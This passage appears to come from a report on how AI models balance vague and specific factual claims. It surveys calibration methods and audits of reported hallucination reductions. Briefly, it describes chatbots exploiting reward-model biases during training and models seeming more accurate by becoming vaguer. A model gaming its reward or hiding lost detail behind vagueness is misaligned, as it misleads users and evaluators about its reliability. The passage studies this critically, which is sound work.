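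A corrected reward model may no longer favour length in a fixed set of test answers, but training makes the chatbot search for new answers that score well, and these may exploit a different weakness. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish between removing a bias, moving it and overcorrecting it, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They found that none of 30 published attempts to correct biases reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart.

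After retraining the reward model against vagueness, the researchers tested it on fixed pairs of answers and on RewardBench. They did not train a chatbot on the corrected scores, so it is unclear how the retraining would affect a chatbot's answers. The chatbot might give more of the details it knows. It might also invent details, since some reward models favour precise-looking falsehoods. Counting its correct and incorrect specific claims before and after training would show which had happened.

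Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, trained chatbots on a corrected reward model. Their method adjusts only the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score, and it can correct several features at once. It raised average accuracy on JudgeBiasBench by 6.9 percentage points across five reward models. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the resulting chatbots as less wordy and less flattering, with answers of similar quality. Correcting several biases together should leave fewer for training to exploit, but these ratings could still miss a loss of specific facts.

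### Conditions that could change a rater's choice

A rater's circumstances probably affect ratings as much as the answers do. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters short of time may rely on superficial features, and that raters may disagree about what words such as "helpful" mean. It recommends an "unsure" option so that raters don't have to invent a preference. These warnings are about ratings in general, but they may also apply to raters comparing answers A and B about Agnes Tarrow.

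| Condition | Likely to favour specific answers | Likely to favour vague answers | Evidence on vague and specific answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A hurried rater takes exact dates as a sign of knowledge | A hurried rater takes a broad list as a sign of completeness | No direct test |
| Expertise | An expert notices that B leaves out what matters | An expert notices the three errors in A | Three experts usually preferred specific answers, with no comparison group |
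| Instructions | "Reward answers that give the reader useful facts" | "Penalise any false statement" or "Reward humility" | OpenAI's suspicion about InstructGPT, with no comparison group |
| Access to sources | The rater can confirm A's seven correct claims | The rater can refute A's three wrong ones | No direct test |

Raters with more time, expertise and access to sources should find more errors, which should help specific answers that are correct and hurt those that are wrong. How much an error counts against an answer then depends on the rater's instructions. A rater who must reject any answer with a mistake will choose a vague answer without one over a specific answer that contains one, however well they understand what the specific answer adds. A rater who weighs useful facts against errors may still choose the specific answer.

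The experiments in these studies altered the tone, hedges or level of detail of the answers, but none of the studies varied any of the four conditions while people compared vague and specific answers. Expertise would be the easiest condition to test, because the 100 pairs from the vagueness study already have expert judgements. Researchers could give the same pairs to crowd workers and see whether people who don't know the subject choose the vague answers more often.

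## Choosing how specific each claim should be

A vague claim is right when the speaker knows nothing more specific, as with the archivist who had only a school photograph. It is difficult to get a model to be vague only where it lacks more specific information. Several methods attempt this claim by claim, usually by editing an answer after the model has written it.

### Deleting doubtful claims

The simplest edit is to delete whatever the model is unsure of. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to do this with a statistical guarantee. If the user sets the acceptable error rate, $\alpha$, to 20%, at least 80% of the edited answers should contain no errors.

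The method, *conformal factuality*, has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims.
2. A program gives each claim a confidence score. In the main version, GPT-4 answers the same prompt five more times, and the score is the number of those answers that include the claim.
3. The program deletes every claim that scores below a cutoff.
4. GPT-4 joins the remaining claims into a new answer.

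The guarantee comes from how the researchers choose the cutoff. They label the claims in a set of sample answers by hand. For each answer, they find the lowest cutoff that would remove all its errors, which is just above the highest confidence score among those errors. They then rank the $n$ cutoffs from lowest to highest and use the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 labelled answers and an $\alpha$ of 20%, they use the 41st cutoff.

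If a new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the cutoff it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions in the ranking. The 41st cutoff therefore has a 41/51 chance, just over 80%, of being high enough. This is called *conformal prediction*. The guarantee holds even when the confidence scores are bad, though bad scores make the method delete more correct claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers from each of three sets of questions. On biographies of people from the FActScore study, 25% to 30% of GPT-4's original answers were free of errors. The method raised this to about 80% and deleted around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, it raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points and deleted about a quarter of the claims.

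A biography loses half its content partly because the target is strict. If an answer has ten claims and their errors are independent, each claim needs about a 98% chance of being right for the answer to have an 80% chance of being entirely right. Many of the deleted claims were also wrong. GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy gave an exact date and place of birth and three nominations for a literary award. The edited version drops all of these and keeps the claims about his newspaper, books and teaching.

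The guarantee holds on average over many questions and many possible sets of labelled answers, so a developer with one small set could get a lower share of error-free answers than promised. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data in half, using one half to set the cutoff and the other to test it, the share of error-free answers varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The guarantee also doesn't cover usefulness, since an empty answer contains no errors. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the cutoff may be so high that it removes most or all of an answer.

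Deleting claims can also leave gaps in an argument, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the remaining claims must be coherent as well as correct.

Deletion is also wasteful. A model may be unsure of Tarrow's exact date of birth but confident of the decade, and deleting the date loses both. Mohri and Hashimoto's software only deletes claims, but the proof behind conformal factuality would also allow making them less specific. It covers any series of answers that ends with no answer, including one that moves from the year to the decade to the century.

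### Replacing a doubtful claim with a coarser one

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, by Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, describes a method called *Selective Abstraction* that makes doubtful claims coarser instead of removing them. One of its examples is from February 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Other telescopes had done so nearly two decades earlier, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value after the mistake. The coarser claim "JWST has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been true and still worth saying.

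The method uses the same language model throughout:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. It splits the answer into claims.
3. It states how confident it is in each claim, as a percentage.
4. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a ladder of increasingly coarse versions, ending in silence, and states its confidence in each version.
5. A program picks the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold, or drops the claim if there isn't one.
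6. The model rewrites the selected claims as readable text.

The table applies this to the earlier birth-date ladder, where the probabilities were 0.40 for the exact day, 0.60 for the year, 0.90 for the decade and 0.99 for the century. We assume that the model's stated confidence matches these probabilities and that the splitter treats the date as one claim.

| Threshold | Deletion | Selective Abstraction |
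|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 May 1897 | 4 May 1897 |
| 50% | Nothing | 1897 |
| 85% | Nothing | The 1890s |
| 95% | Nothing | The 19th century |

The threshold therefore determines how cautious the answer is. A developer can set it by hand, or choose a target error rate and calculate the threshold from labelled examples, much as Mohri and Hashimoto do. In tests that used 30% of the questions as labelled examples, error rates on the remaining questions averaged close to the target but varied somewhat between runs.

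### Measuring how much information survives

A precision score would always favour a higher threshold, so Goren and colleagues also measure how much information an edited answer keeps. They treat a claim as a filter on a set of people, places or things. "Alan Turing was born in London" narrows the set of all people to those born in London. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the full set and $\mathcal{E}_c$ is the part that fits claim $c$, the claim's information is

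$$I(c)=1-\frac{\log|\mathcal{E}_c|}{\log|\mathcal{E}|}$$

A claim that fits everyone, such as "Turing was a person", scores 0, and a claim that fits only one person scores 1. The number of people each claim fits is taken from Wikidata, which listed 12,352,844 people, including 20,313 born in London and 135,340 born in England. "Born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28.

The logarithm makes these scores easy to tell apart. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, 1 minus the probability of the claim, would give about 0.998 for London and 0.989 for England. With the logarithm, each tenfold narrowing of the set of all people adds about 0.14. If births were spread evenly over time, going from the century to the decade would add 0.14, as would going from the decade to the year, and going from the year to the exact day would add about 0.36. This avoids a weakness of GRANOLA QA, which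 reduces the score by the same proportion at every step of its list, however much that step narrows the claim.

The information in an answer is the sum of the information in its distinct claims, and *coverage* is the edited answer's total divided by the original's. Coverage counts false details as information, so an edit that only corrected errors could lower it without any loss to the reader. The counts also depend on what Wikidata records. Goren and colleagues compared the counts with web research and human judgements and concluded that they were good enough for these experiments, but not as a general definition of information.

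The researchers plot the share of unsupported claims, which they call risk, against coverage. Each threshold gives one point on this *risk-coverage curve*. A good method has low risk at every level of coverage, so a smaller area under the curve is better.

The experiments tested five models on the FActScore biographies and 76 questions from LongFact, with a language model searching Wikipedia for evidence. The table compares Selective Abstraction with deleting claims below the same thresholds.

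| Questions and model | Area with deletion (× 100) | Area with Selective Abstraction (× 100) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, GPT-5.2 | 11.64 | 7.49 | 35.61% |
| FActScore, average of five models | 47.19 | 38.50 | 20.68% |
| LongFact, GPT-5.2 | 13.99 | 12.50 | 10.65% |
| LongFact, average of five models | 25.77 | 22.13 | 13.24% |

Selective Abstraction beat deletion in all ten results, though the headline figure of "up to 35.61%" is the best of the ten. Its advantage was smaller over a method in which the model revises each doubtful claim without first writing a ladder. Against that method, the average reduction was about 7% on FActScore and 8% on LongFact, and one of the ten results was slightly worse. Much of the benefit may therefore come from rewriting doubtful claims instead of deleting them, with the ladder adding a little more.

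DRAG, which combines what several sampled answers have in common, did not transfer well to long answers. At the same coverage, its share of unsupported claims was 16 percentage points higher on FActScore and 26 points higher on LongFact.

### When the edited text becomes too vague

An information score doesn't measure whether the result is worth reading. One published example is an answer by Qwen3-30B about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a 2014 fundraising campaign in which people filmed themselves pouring iced water over their heads. The table gives the answer's scores at different thresholds.

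| Threshold | Unsupported claims | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.72% | 100% |
| 90% | 35.00% | 66.86% |
| 95% | 25.81% | 49.35% |

At the highest threshold, the answer contains sentences that could have come from answer B. In it, "Oprah participated in an event", Beyoncé "joined an online activity", and the challenge is "a marketing campaign in marketing history".

The edit also made one fact misleading. In the original answer, the campaign raised $115 million in eight weeks and "an additional $2.8 million" during the 2010s. The edited versions leave out the $115 million but keep the $2.8 million, so a reader would assume that the smaller sum was the total. The selection step compares each claim with the threshold separately, without checking whether removing one claim changes what another implies.

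Goren and colleagues recognise that making claims coarser may remove details a reader needs. They had human and model judges compare edited and unedited answers. The judges generally preferred the edited ones, though the strength of the preference varied between models. This is encouraging, but individual edited answers can still be as empty as the one about the Ice Bucket Challenge, even if judges prefer edited answers on average.

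### Turning a spread of answers into one claim

Selective Abstraction uses the model's stated confidence, while *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) measures how much the model's answers vary. The paper gives the example of a model that is unsure which US city is the largest. The model could reply "Possibly Los Angeles", "60% Los Angeles" or "I don't know", but with this method it would reply "A coastal city".

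Suppose a model is asked 100 times when Tarrow was born, and it gives 1897 in 45 answers, 1898 in 25, 1894 in 20 and 1920 in 10. The method builds a group of answers, starting with the most common, 1897, and adding 1898, then 1894, then 1920, in order of closeness. A language model then writes a claim that covers the answers in the group and excludes the rest. If the group must contain at least 40 of the 100 answers, the claim is "1897". If it must contain at least 90, the claim could be "the 1890s".

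Adding the closest answers first makes the group easier to describe. Adding the most frequent ones first could produce a group such as 1897, 1850 and 1920, which no short claim would fit.

The researchers use labelled questions to choose the required share. They test each possible share and keep only those whose error rate is very unlikely to exceed the target. As in Mohri and Hashimoto's method, the guarantee covers accuracy but not usefulness.

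The experiment tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. Making the model's answers less specific raised its accuracy above GPT-4o's published score of 38.2%. For example, the model wrongly answered that the singer Pepi Litman was born in Kyiv. The less specific answer "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, but the even less specific "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was right.

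The small model won by being less specific, so its higher accuracy does not mean that it knew more than GPT-4o. The researchers changed SimpleQA's grading instructions so that a less specific answer could count as correct, although the benchmark was designed to require the specific fact. GPT-4o also wrote the coarser claims for the small model. (Jiang and colleagues describe the winner as a 7B model, meaning 7 billion parameters, but the model in the experiment has 8 billion.) They are open about how the model won, but anyone who saw only the two accuracy figures could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

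A fairer comparison is with a version of the same model that says "I don't know" when its most common answer doesn't come up often enough. On SimpleQA, coarser answers were considerably more accurate than this version's answers at comparable levels of caution. Informativeness, measured by how improbable each claim would be to someone who had seen only the question, fell steadily as accuracy rose, so the answers lost information gradually instead of becoming empty all at once.

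Asking the model to be less specific worked less well. The model tended to replace every name with "someone" or "something", whatever confidence level the researchers requested.

Sampling 100 answers takes a lot of compute, so *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025 preprint) also fine-tuned the small model on 3,770 examples to rewrite a claim directly. The fine-tuned model kept 4 July 1776 as the date of the founding of the United States at every level of confidence. In "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994", it replaced the date with "in the year 1994" at a moderate level and "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate" at a higher one.

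The last version isn't a coarse claim, because it doesn't follow from the original. Someone born on 8 May 1994 was certainly born in 1994, but 8 May may not be an uncommon birthday. The rewriter also replaced a claim anyone could check with one that hardly anyone would know how to check. A tester should therefore confirm both that each rewritten claim follows from the original and that it scores higher.

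### Keeping the detail and stating the odds

An unsure model can be honest by coarsening its claim or by giving the specific claim with a probability, such as "I think there is a 60% chance that she was born in 1897." In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) train a model to give such probabilities by rewarding it for how well readers can predict facts from its answers.

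During training, the model writes a paragraph on a topic. A reader, played by another language model, then gets a related question and uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers. If the reader gives the correct answer $y$ a probability of $f_y$, the reward is

$$R=\log f_y$$

The reward is 0 if the reader is certain of the correct answer and very negative if the reader thinks the correct answer is almost impossible. On average, it is highest when the reader's probabilities match the true ones, so overconfidence and excessive doubt both lower the average reward.

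The table applies this to the question "In which year was Tarrow born?" In this example, she was certainly born in the 1890s, with a 60% chance that the year was 1897. The reader spreads any remaining probability evenly over the years that the answer leaves open.

| Answer | Reward if she was born in 1897 | Reward if she was born in 1896 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1897 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
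| 60% chance of 1897, otherwise another year in the 1890s | −0.51 | −3.11 | −1.55 |
| The 1890s | −2.30 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| The 19th century | −4.61 | −4.61 | −4.61 |

The specific year with a stated probability scores best because it gives the reader all the information the model has. The decade scores second, and the century scores much lower. Unlike factual precision, this reward penalizes a vague answer whenever the reader needs the detail. If the question were only whether Tarrow was born in the 19th century, all four answers would score the same.

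Band and colleagues first sampled many paragraphs from Llama 2 7B, had Claude 2 summarise them with confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the summaries. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning with the reward above. For comparison, they trained another version to give correct answers without stating its confidence.

Both human and simulated readers of the first model's paragraphs made forecasts that matched reality much more closely, though their top answers were right about as often. A model could pass a simple calibration test by attaching its average accuracy to every claim, but this wouldn't help readers decide which claims to trust. A check for this found that the individual confidence levels varied widely and roughly matched the share of correct answers at each level.

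The results on biographies were less clear. The models that stated their confidence also had higher factual precision than the model trained for correctness, even before reinforcement learning. Band and colleagues found this surprising and attribute it to a higher proportion of vaguer claims that still count as correct.

Their sample biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne shows how this can happen. The model assigns 75% confidence to the claim that he was chief designer for teams "like Ferrari and McLaren" and 50% to the claim that he designed cars for three others. It expresses certainty only about the vaguest claim, that he had "a profound impact on the development of Formula 1 cars".

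Stated probabilities have practical drawbacks too. Jiang and colleagues point out that people may interpret words such as "likely" differently, and that programs that use a model's answers may have no way to handle a claim marked as 60% likely. A less specific claim, such as "born in the 1890s," is easier to use, although it contains less information.

### A score that rewards the right level of detail

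*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler version of the ladder, with a score for judging when a coarser claim is worth making. Its method, *compositional selective specificity*, either keeps the original (fine) version of each claim, replaces it with one coarser version, or leaves it out. It uses a separate scorer to estimate how well the available evidence supports each version, instead of asking the model how confident it is.

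The score, which they call overcommitment-aware utility, gives each claim in the original draft the following points and then takes the average.

| Choice | If the evidence supports it | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the fine claim | 1 | −1 |
| Use the coarse claim | 0.6 | −1 |
| Leave the claim out | 0 | 0 |

These points imply a rule for choosing between the options. Let $p_f$ be the probability that the fine claim has support and $p_c$ the probability that the coarse one does. The expected scores are

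$$U_f=p_f-(1-p_f)=2p_f-1,\qquad U_c=0.6\,p_c-(1-p_c)=1.6\,p_c-1$$

The fine claim is better than the coarse one when $2p_f>1.6\,p_c$, which simplifies to

$$p_f>0.8\,p_c$$

The coarse claim is better than silence when $1.6\,p_c>1$, that is, when $p_c$ is above 0.625, and the fine claim is when $p_f$ is above 0.5.

In the birth-date example, the year has a probability of 0.60 and the decade 0.90. The model should give the decade, because the year would need a probability above 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72 to have the higher expected score. The expected scores are 0.20 for the year and 0.44 for the decade. If the exact day were the fine claim and the year the coarse one, the model should leave the date out, because their probabilities, 0.40 and 0.60, are both too low.

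Huang and colleagues don't apply these cutoffs directly, because their support scores aren't exact probabilities. Instead, they use labelled data to choose one cutoff for fine claims and another for coarse ones. They pick the pair with the highest utility among those that keep a cautious estimate of the rate of unsupported claims below 10%.

### What the edits changed

They tested the method on the 11,705 claims in GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact questions. *Support precision* is the factual precision of the edited answers. To calculate *specificity kept*, they count each fine claim as 1 and each coarse one as 0.6, whether or not it is supported, and divide the total by the number of original claims.

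| Method | Claims left | Support precision | Specificity kept | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.846 |
| Keep or reject whole answers | 7,365 | 0.983 | 0.629 | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 0.988 | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Coarsen or delete, with preset cutoffs | 10,948 | 0.993 | 0.863 | 0.852 |
| Coarsen or delete, with cutoffs chosen from data | 11,085 | 0.987 | 0.938 | 0.913 |
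| Perfect choices | 11,056 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.936 |

The method with cutoffs chosen from data raised support precision from 0.923 to 0.987 and kept 0.938 of the specificity. It had the highest utility of any method that doesn't need to know the right answers in advance.

The version with preset cutoffs had the highest precision of these methods but much lower utility. Judging from the published totals, it made about 2,100 claims vaguer, compared with about 260 for the version with chosen cutoffs. A developer who compared the two only on precision would have picked the one with preset cutoffs.

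These totals also show that coarsening contributed little to the main result. The version with chosen cutoffs kept about as many fine claims as the version that only deletes, and added about 260 coarse claims, about 245 of them supported. The added claims account for the whole difference in utility between the two versions (0.913 against 0.902). Most of the improvement over the unedited answers came from deleting about 620 claims. Coarsening may matter more for a weaker model, since 92% of GPT-5.4's original claims were already supported.

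### Where the score still favours vagueness

The utility score penalises needless vagueness better than factual precision does. If every claim is coarse and supported, precision is 100% but utility is only 0.6, below the 0.846 of GPT-5.4's unedited answers.

The table shows what happens if answer A about Tarrow is the draft and the coarse options are the vague claims in answer B.

| Version of answer A | Supported fine claims | Supported coarse claims | Unsupported claims | Utility |
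|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Errors deleted | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Errors made coarser | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Everything made coarser (answer B) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.60 |

The best version keeps A's seven correct claims and is vague only about the three claims A got wrong. But B still has higher utility than the unedited A. In general, making every claim vague improves an answer's utility if fewer than 80% of its original claims are supported, so a weak model could gain from answering like B.

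The score also depends on the draft. A coarse claim gets 0.6 because it replaces a finer one. If a model had written answer B as its first draft, every claim would count as fine and the score would be 1.00. The measure can show whether an editor has removed too much detail, but it can't compare two models that start with different drafts.

All coarse versions also earn the same credit. If the coarse option for Tarrow's year of birth were the century instead of the decade, its expected score would rise from 0.44 to 0.58, because the century is more likely to be right, and "Tarrow was born" would score 0.60. So when a program generates the coarse options, the scoring still rewards the vaguest claim unless someone checks that the options are as specific as they can be. An information measure like the one in Selective Abstraction could give the decade more credit than the century.

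The value of 0.6 is itself arbitrary. Huang and colleagues used it in every experiment and give no argument for it. If a supported coarse claim earns $\gamma$ points, the fine claim is better when

$$p_f>\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,p_c$$

and the coarse claim is better than silence when $p_c>1/(1+\gamma)$. For the year and decade in the Tarrow example, the choice changes when $\gamma$ is one third. Below that, the model should give the year, and above it, the decade. A biographer who needs the year might set $\gamma$ low, while someone who only wants to know whether Tarrow was a Victorian might set it close to 1.

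The penalty for errors matters in the same way, and no single set of points suits every reader. Suppose an unsupported claim lost 3 points instead of 1, as might suit medical advice. The fine claim would then need a probability above 0.9 times the coarse one's, and the coarse claim would need a probability above about 0.83 to be better than saying nothing.

The finding that coarsening beats deletion depends less on these choices. With the same edits, about 245 supported coarse claims and 17 unsupported ones would still raise utility for any $\gamma$ above about 0.07, though the gain would be very small if $\gamma$ were low.

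### When the model is wrong about what it knows

These methods all need an estimate of how likely each claim is to be true. Selective Abstraction uses the model's own stated confidence, which worked better in Goren and colleagues' tests than estimates based on the probabilities the model assigns to its words. But if the model gives a false date a confidence of 95%, the method leaves the date in.

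The Ice Bucket answer suggests how large this problem can be. The program selected only claims with a stated confidence above 95%, yet the checker found no support for about 26% of the claims in the final text. Some of those claims may be true but missing from Wikipedia, and rewriting may have altered others, but overconfidence is the most likely explanation for a gap of that size.

Sampling several answers avoids relying on the model's description of its own confidence, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time. If it wrongly gives 1896 in all 100 answers, Conformal Linguistic Calibration will treat 1896 as certain.

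Labelled examples can correct for a model that is generally overconfident, because the threshold rises until enough errors disappear. But the higher threshold also removes some correct claims or makes them less specific, because the examples can't be used to tell which confident claims are false. They also help only if later questions resemble the examples. A threshold set on biographies of famous people could be much too low for people like Tarrow.

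Huang and colleagues' scorer checks claims against evidence, so it can detect a confident error if the evidence contradicts it. It is therefore closer to a fact-checker than to a test of the model's knowledge, and it needs good evidence for each question. Its edits also depend on whether the splitter and the rewriter work correctly.

### Making a weak system look reliable

Huang and colleagues warn that their method could make weak systems "appear trustworthy through vagueness alone". Suppose a strong model gets all ten claims about Tarrow right, while a weak one gets only five right and an editor replaces the other five with true but less specific versions. Both answers have a precision of 100%. The weak model's answer scores 0.8 for specificity, but a report that gave only precision would not show this difference.

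They therefore recommend publishing three figures together: support precision, how much specificity was kept, and *supported specificity*, which counts only the detail that the evidence supports. Goren and colleagues add that a system should tell users when it has made a claim less specific, and that nobody should treat the coarser claim as independently verified. A reader can't tell from "Tarrow was born in the 1890s" whether an editor checked the claim against a parish register or a model gave the decade because its confidence in the exact year was low.

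## Checking whether a reported gain in accuracy is real

When a developer announces that a new model makes fewer factual errors, the model may be getting more facts right or just giving vaguer answers. Six checks can help tell which. A reader who has only the published figures can usually only count claims, but anyone who can run both the old and new models can do all six.

| Check | What to do | What it can miss |
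|---|---|---|
| Count claims | Get the number of correct and wrong claims per answer and the number of declined requests, as well as the error rate | Vague claims, which count as much as specific ones |
| Match claims | Compare the old and new answers point by point, and sort each vanished error into corrected, coarsened, hedged or dropped | Whether the new model could have given the details it left out |
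| Equalise the answers | Compare the models at the same length and specificity, or along a whole risk-coverage curve | Whether the remaining details are the ones a reader needs |
| Ask for exact details | Ask short questions, and count correct, wrong, coarse and declined answers separately | What the model does in a long answer, when nobody asks for a particular detail |
| Score an empty answer | Put obvious truths through the same scorer | How far either model exploits the scorer's weakness |
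| Ask readers | Have people judge how useful the answers are, without knowing which model wrote them | Errors that the readers don't notice |

### A worked audit

Suppose a company announces that its new model makes half as many factual errors as its old one. An auditor has both models write biographies of 100 people, including Agnes Tarrow, and checks them against reliable sources. In this invented example, the old biographies contain 1,600 correct claims and 400 wrong ones, and the new biographies contain 1,800 correct and 200 wrong. Precision rises from 80% to 90%. The counts look good too, since both models make 2,000 claims and the new model makes 200 more correct ones.

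Next, the auditor matches the claims in the old and new answers. Suppose answer A is the old biography of Tarrow. If the new biography gives 1971 as the year of her death instead of 1968, it has corrected an error. If it says she graduated "after the First World War", it has made the claim coarser. If it says "perhaps 412 species", it has hedged the claim, and if it gives no number, it has dropped the claim. The auditor sorts the old model's correct claims in the same way, because the new model may have lost details that the old one got right.

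| In the new biography | Old claim was wrong | Old claim was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, exact detail | 40 | 1,180 |
| True but coarser claim | 150 | 300 |
| Hedged claim | 20 | 20 |
| Nothing on this point | 30 | 80 |
| Wrong detail | 160 | 20 |
| Total | 400 | 1,600 |

The new biographies also make 110 claims on points the old ones didn't mention, 90 of them correct and 20 wrong. These figures add up to the published totals if the scorer accepts every hedged claim.

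Of the 240 errors that disappeared, the new model corrected 40 and made 150 coarser. It also made 40 new errors, so the total fell by only 200. If all the old claims were exact, the number of exact, correct, unhedged claims fell from 1,600 to at most 1,310.

The new model was vague on 38% of the points the old model got wrong and 19% of the points the old model got right, so it can partly predict where it is likely to make a mistake. But for every wrong claim it made vaguer, it also made two correct claims vaguer.

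Some of these changes may be due to chance. A model that writes the same biography twice may give a wrong date the first time and the right one the second, and a scorer may extract different claims from the same text. The auditor should therefore have the old model write a second set of biographies and compare it with the first. If 30 errors turn into correct details between the two sets, the new model's 40 corrections are very weak evidence that it is more accurate.

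The auditor can compare the models at equal specificity by using the 1,400 points on which both give an exact detail without a hedge. The old model is right on 1,200 of these, or 86%, and the new model on 1,220, or 87%. The gain is now just over one percentage point instead of ten. This comparison is slightly unfair to the new model, because it ignores any skill in choosing when to be vague.

A risk-coverage curve takes that skill into account. The new model made 450 claims coarser, so the auditor does the same to the 450 claims the old model is least sure of. If this cuts the old model's errors from 400 to 230, the company could have had most of the improvement by editing the old answers. Repeating the comparison at other levels of caution gives the whole curve. Both models make 2,000 claims in this example, but if the new answers were shorter, the auditor would also need to ask both models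 for answers of the same length, since GPT-4o's shorter biographies were more precise than its longer ones.

The auditor then turns the 2,000 points in the old biographies into short questions, such as "In which year did Tarrow graduate?"

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Coarse or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,610 | 360 | 30 |
| New | 1,630 | 250 | 120 |

Accuracy rose by only one percentage point, from 80.5% to 81.5%. Wrong answers fell by 110, but 90 of those became coarse or declined answers. The auditor also asks the new model about the 450 points on which its biographies were vague. If it answers 260 of these questions correctly, it could have given the detail in more than half of the cases.

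As a control, the auditor scores a list of obvious truths about each person. If the lists score 98%, a higher score from this scorer is poor evidence of a better biography. Finally, people who know the subjects and have access to sources compare 100 pairs of biographies and prefer the old one in 54. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the readers show no clear preference. Asking them to fill in a timeline of each person's life from the biography would measure the lost detail more directly.

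The company's announcement is true, but it would be fairer if it added that the new model corrected one in six of the errors that disappeared, and that its accuracy on direct questions rose only slightly.

### What OpenAI publishes

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI gave claim counts only for real ChatGPT conversations. By those counts, gpt-5-thinking made about 70% fewer wrong claims per answer than o3 but only 6% fewer correct ones. Unless the remaining claims were much vaguer, this was a real improvement.

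The card's charts for LongFact and FActScore give only error rates. With browsing, gpt-5-thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong on LongFact's questions about objects, and o3 got 5.1% wrong, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The results without browsing, in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, are harder to interpret. On the same questions, the older GPT-4o got 1.1% wrong, slightly less than gpt-5-thinking's 1.4%. On FActScore biographies, gpt-5-thinking did better, with an error rate of 3.7% compared with 5.6% for GPT-4o.

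According to a *Nature* passage quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, GPT-5 and o3 performed worse than GPT-4o on LongFact without browsing. The error rates support this, but GPT-4o may have made fewer or safer claims. The chart doesn't include claim counts, so readers can't check.

For GPT-5.2, OpenAI published error rates for both claims and whole answers. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows* reports that the thinking version got 0.8% of its claims wrong, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5, and that the share of answers with a major error fell from 7.3% to 5.8%. Two rates are more informative than one, but a count of claims is still needed because both rates can fall when a model says less.

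For the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026, OpenAI tested the model on conversations in which users had reported a factual error. It measured whether the new answer contained any error and whether it repeated the reported one. The discussion of these results doesn't include how many claims the answers contained or how often the model declined a request. A model could improve on both measures by leaving out the disputed detail.

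The same card's health section uses a better method, which is to adjust scores for length. Longer answers can score higher on HealthBench because they have more chances to meet the grading criteria. On HealthBench Professional, an answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. With error rates, a model can improve its result just by writing less, and a similar adjustment would prevent that.

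A length adjustment can also show when shorter answers are worse. After the October update that made GPT-6 Luna's answers shorter and less accurate, its adjusted HealthBench score fell from 50.4 to 48.2, and its score on the harder questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8. But Infobae reports that OpenAI showed the factual error rates in a chart, without exact figures in the text.

### What Anthropic and Google publish

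Anthropic separates wrong answers from admissions of doubt in at least one of its tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of the questions in the 100Q-Hard test correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. If every other answer was wrong, the error rate was 27%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right, so Mythos Preview's improvement can't have come from declining more questions. But the questions are short, and the results don't show how many claims the model makes in a long answer or how specific those claims are.

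Google mainly publishes accuracy. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, was 72.1%, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Declining to answer can't produce this gain, though guessing more often could account for some of it. Google also announced that error rates had fallen by 55% on the FACTS questions that need a web search and by 35% on those that test a model's memory. In the accompanying paper, Cheng and colleagues give accuracy with 95% confidence intervals, which help readers judge whether a small difference is noise.

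Google's model cards are less helpful. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists evaluation areas including coding, long documents and scientific reasoning, but not factuality. Werth's *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns* criticised Google for not publishing these rates when OpenAI and Anthropic do. In a reply that CCStartup reprinted, a Google spokesperson called improving factuality an ongoing effort.

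These practices may already have changed. All three companies released new flagship models in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

### How short tests score coarse and declined answers

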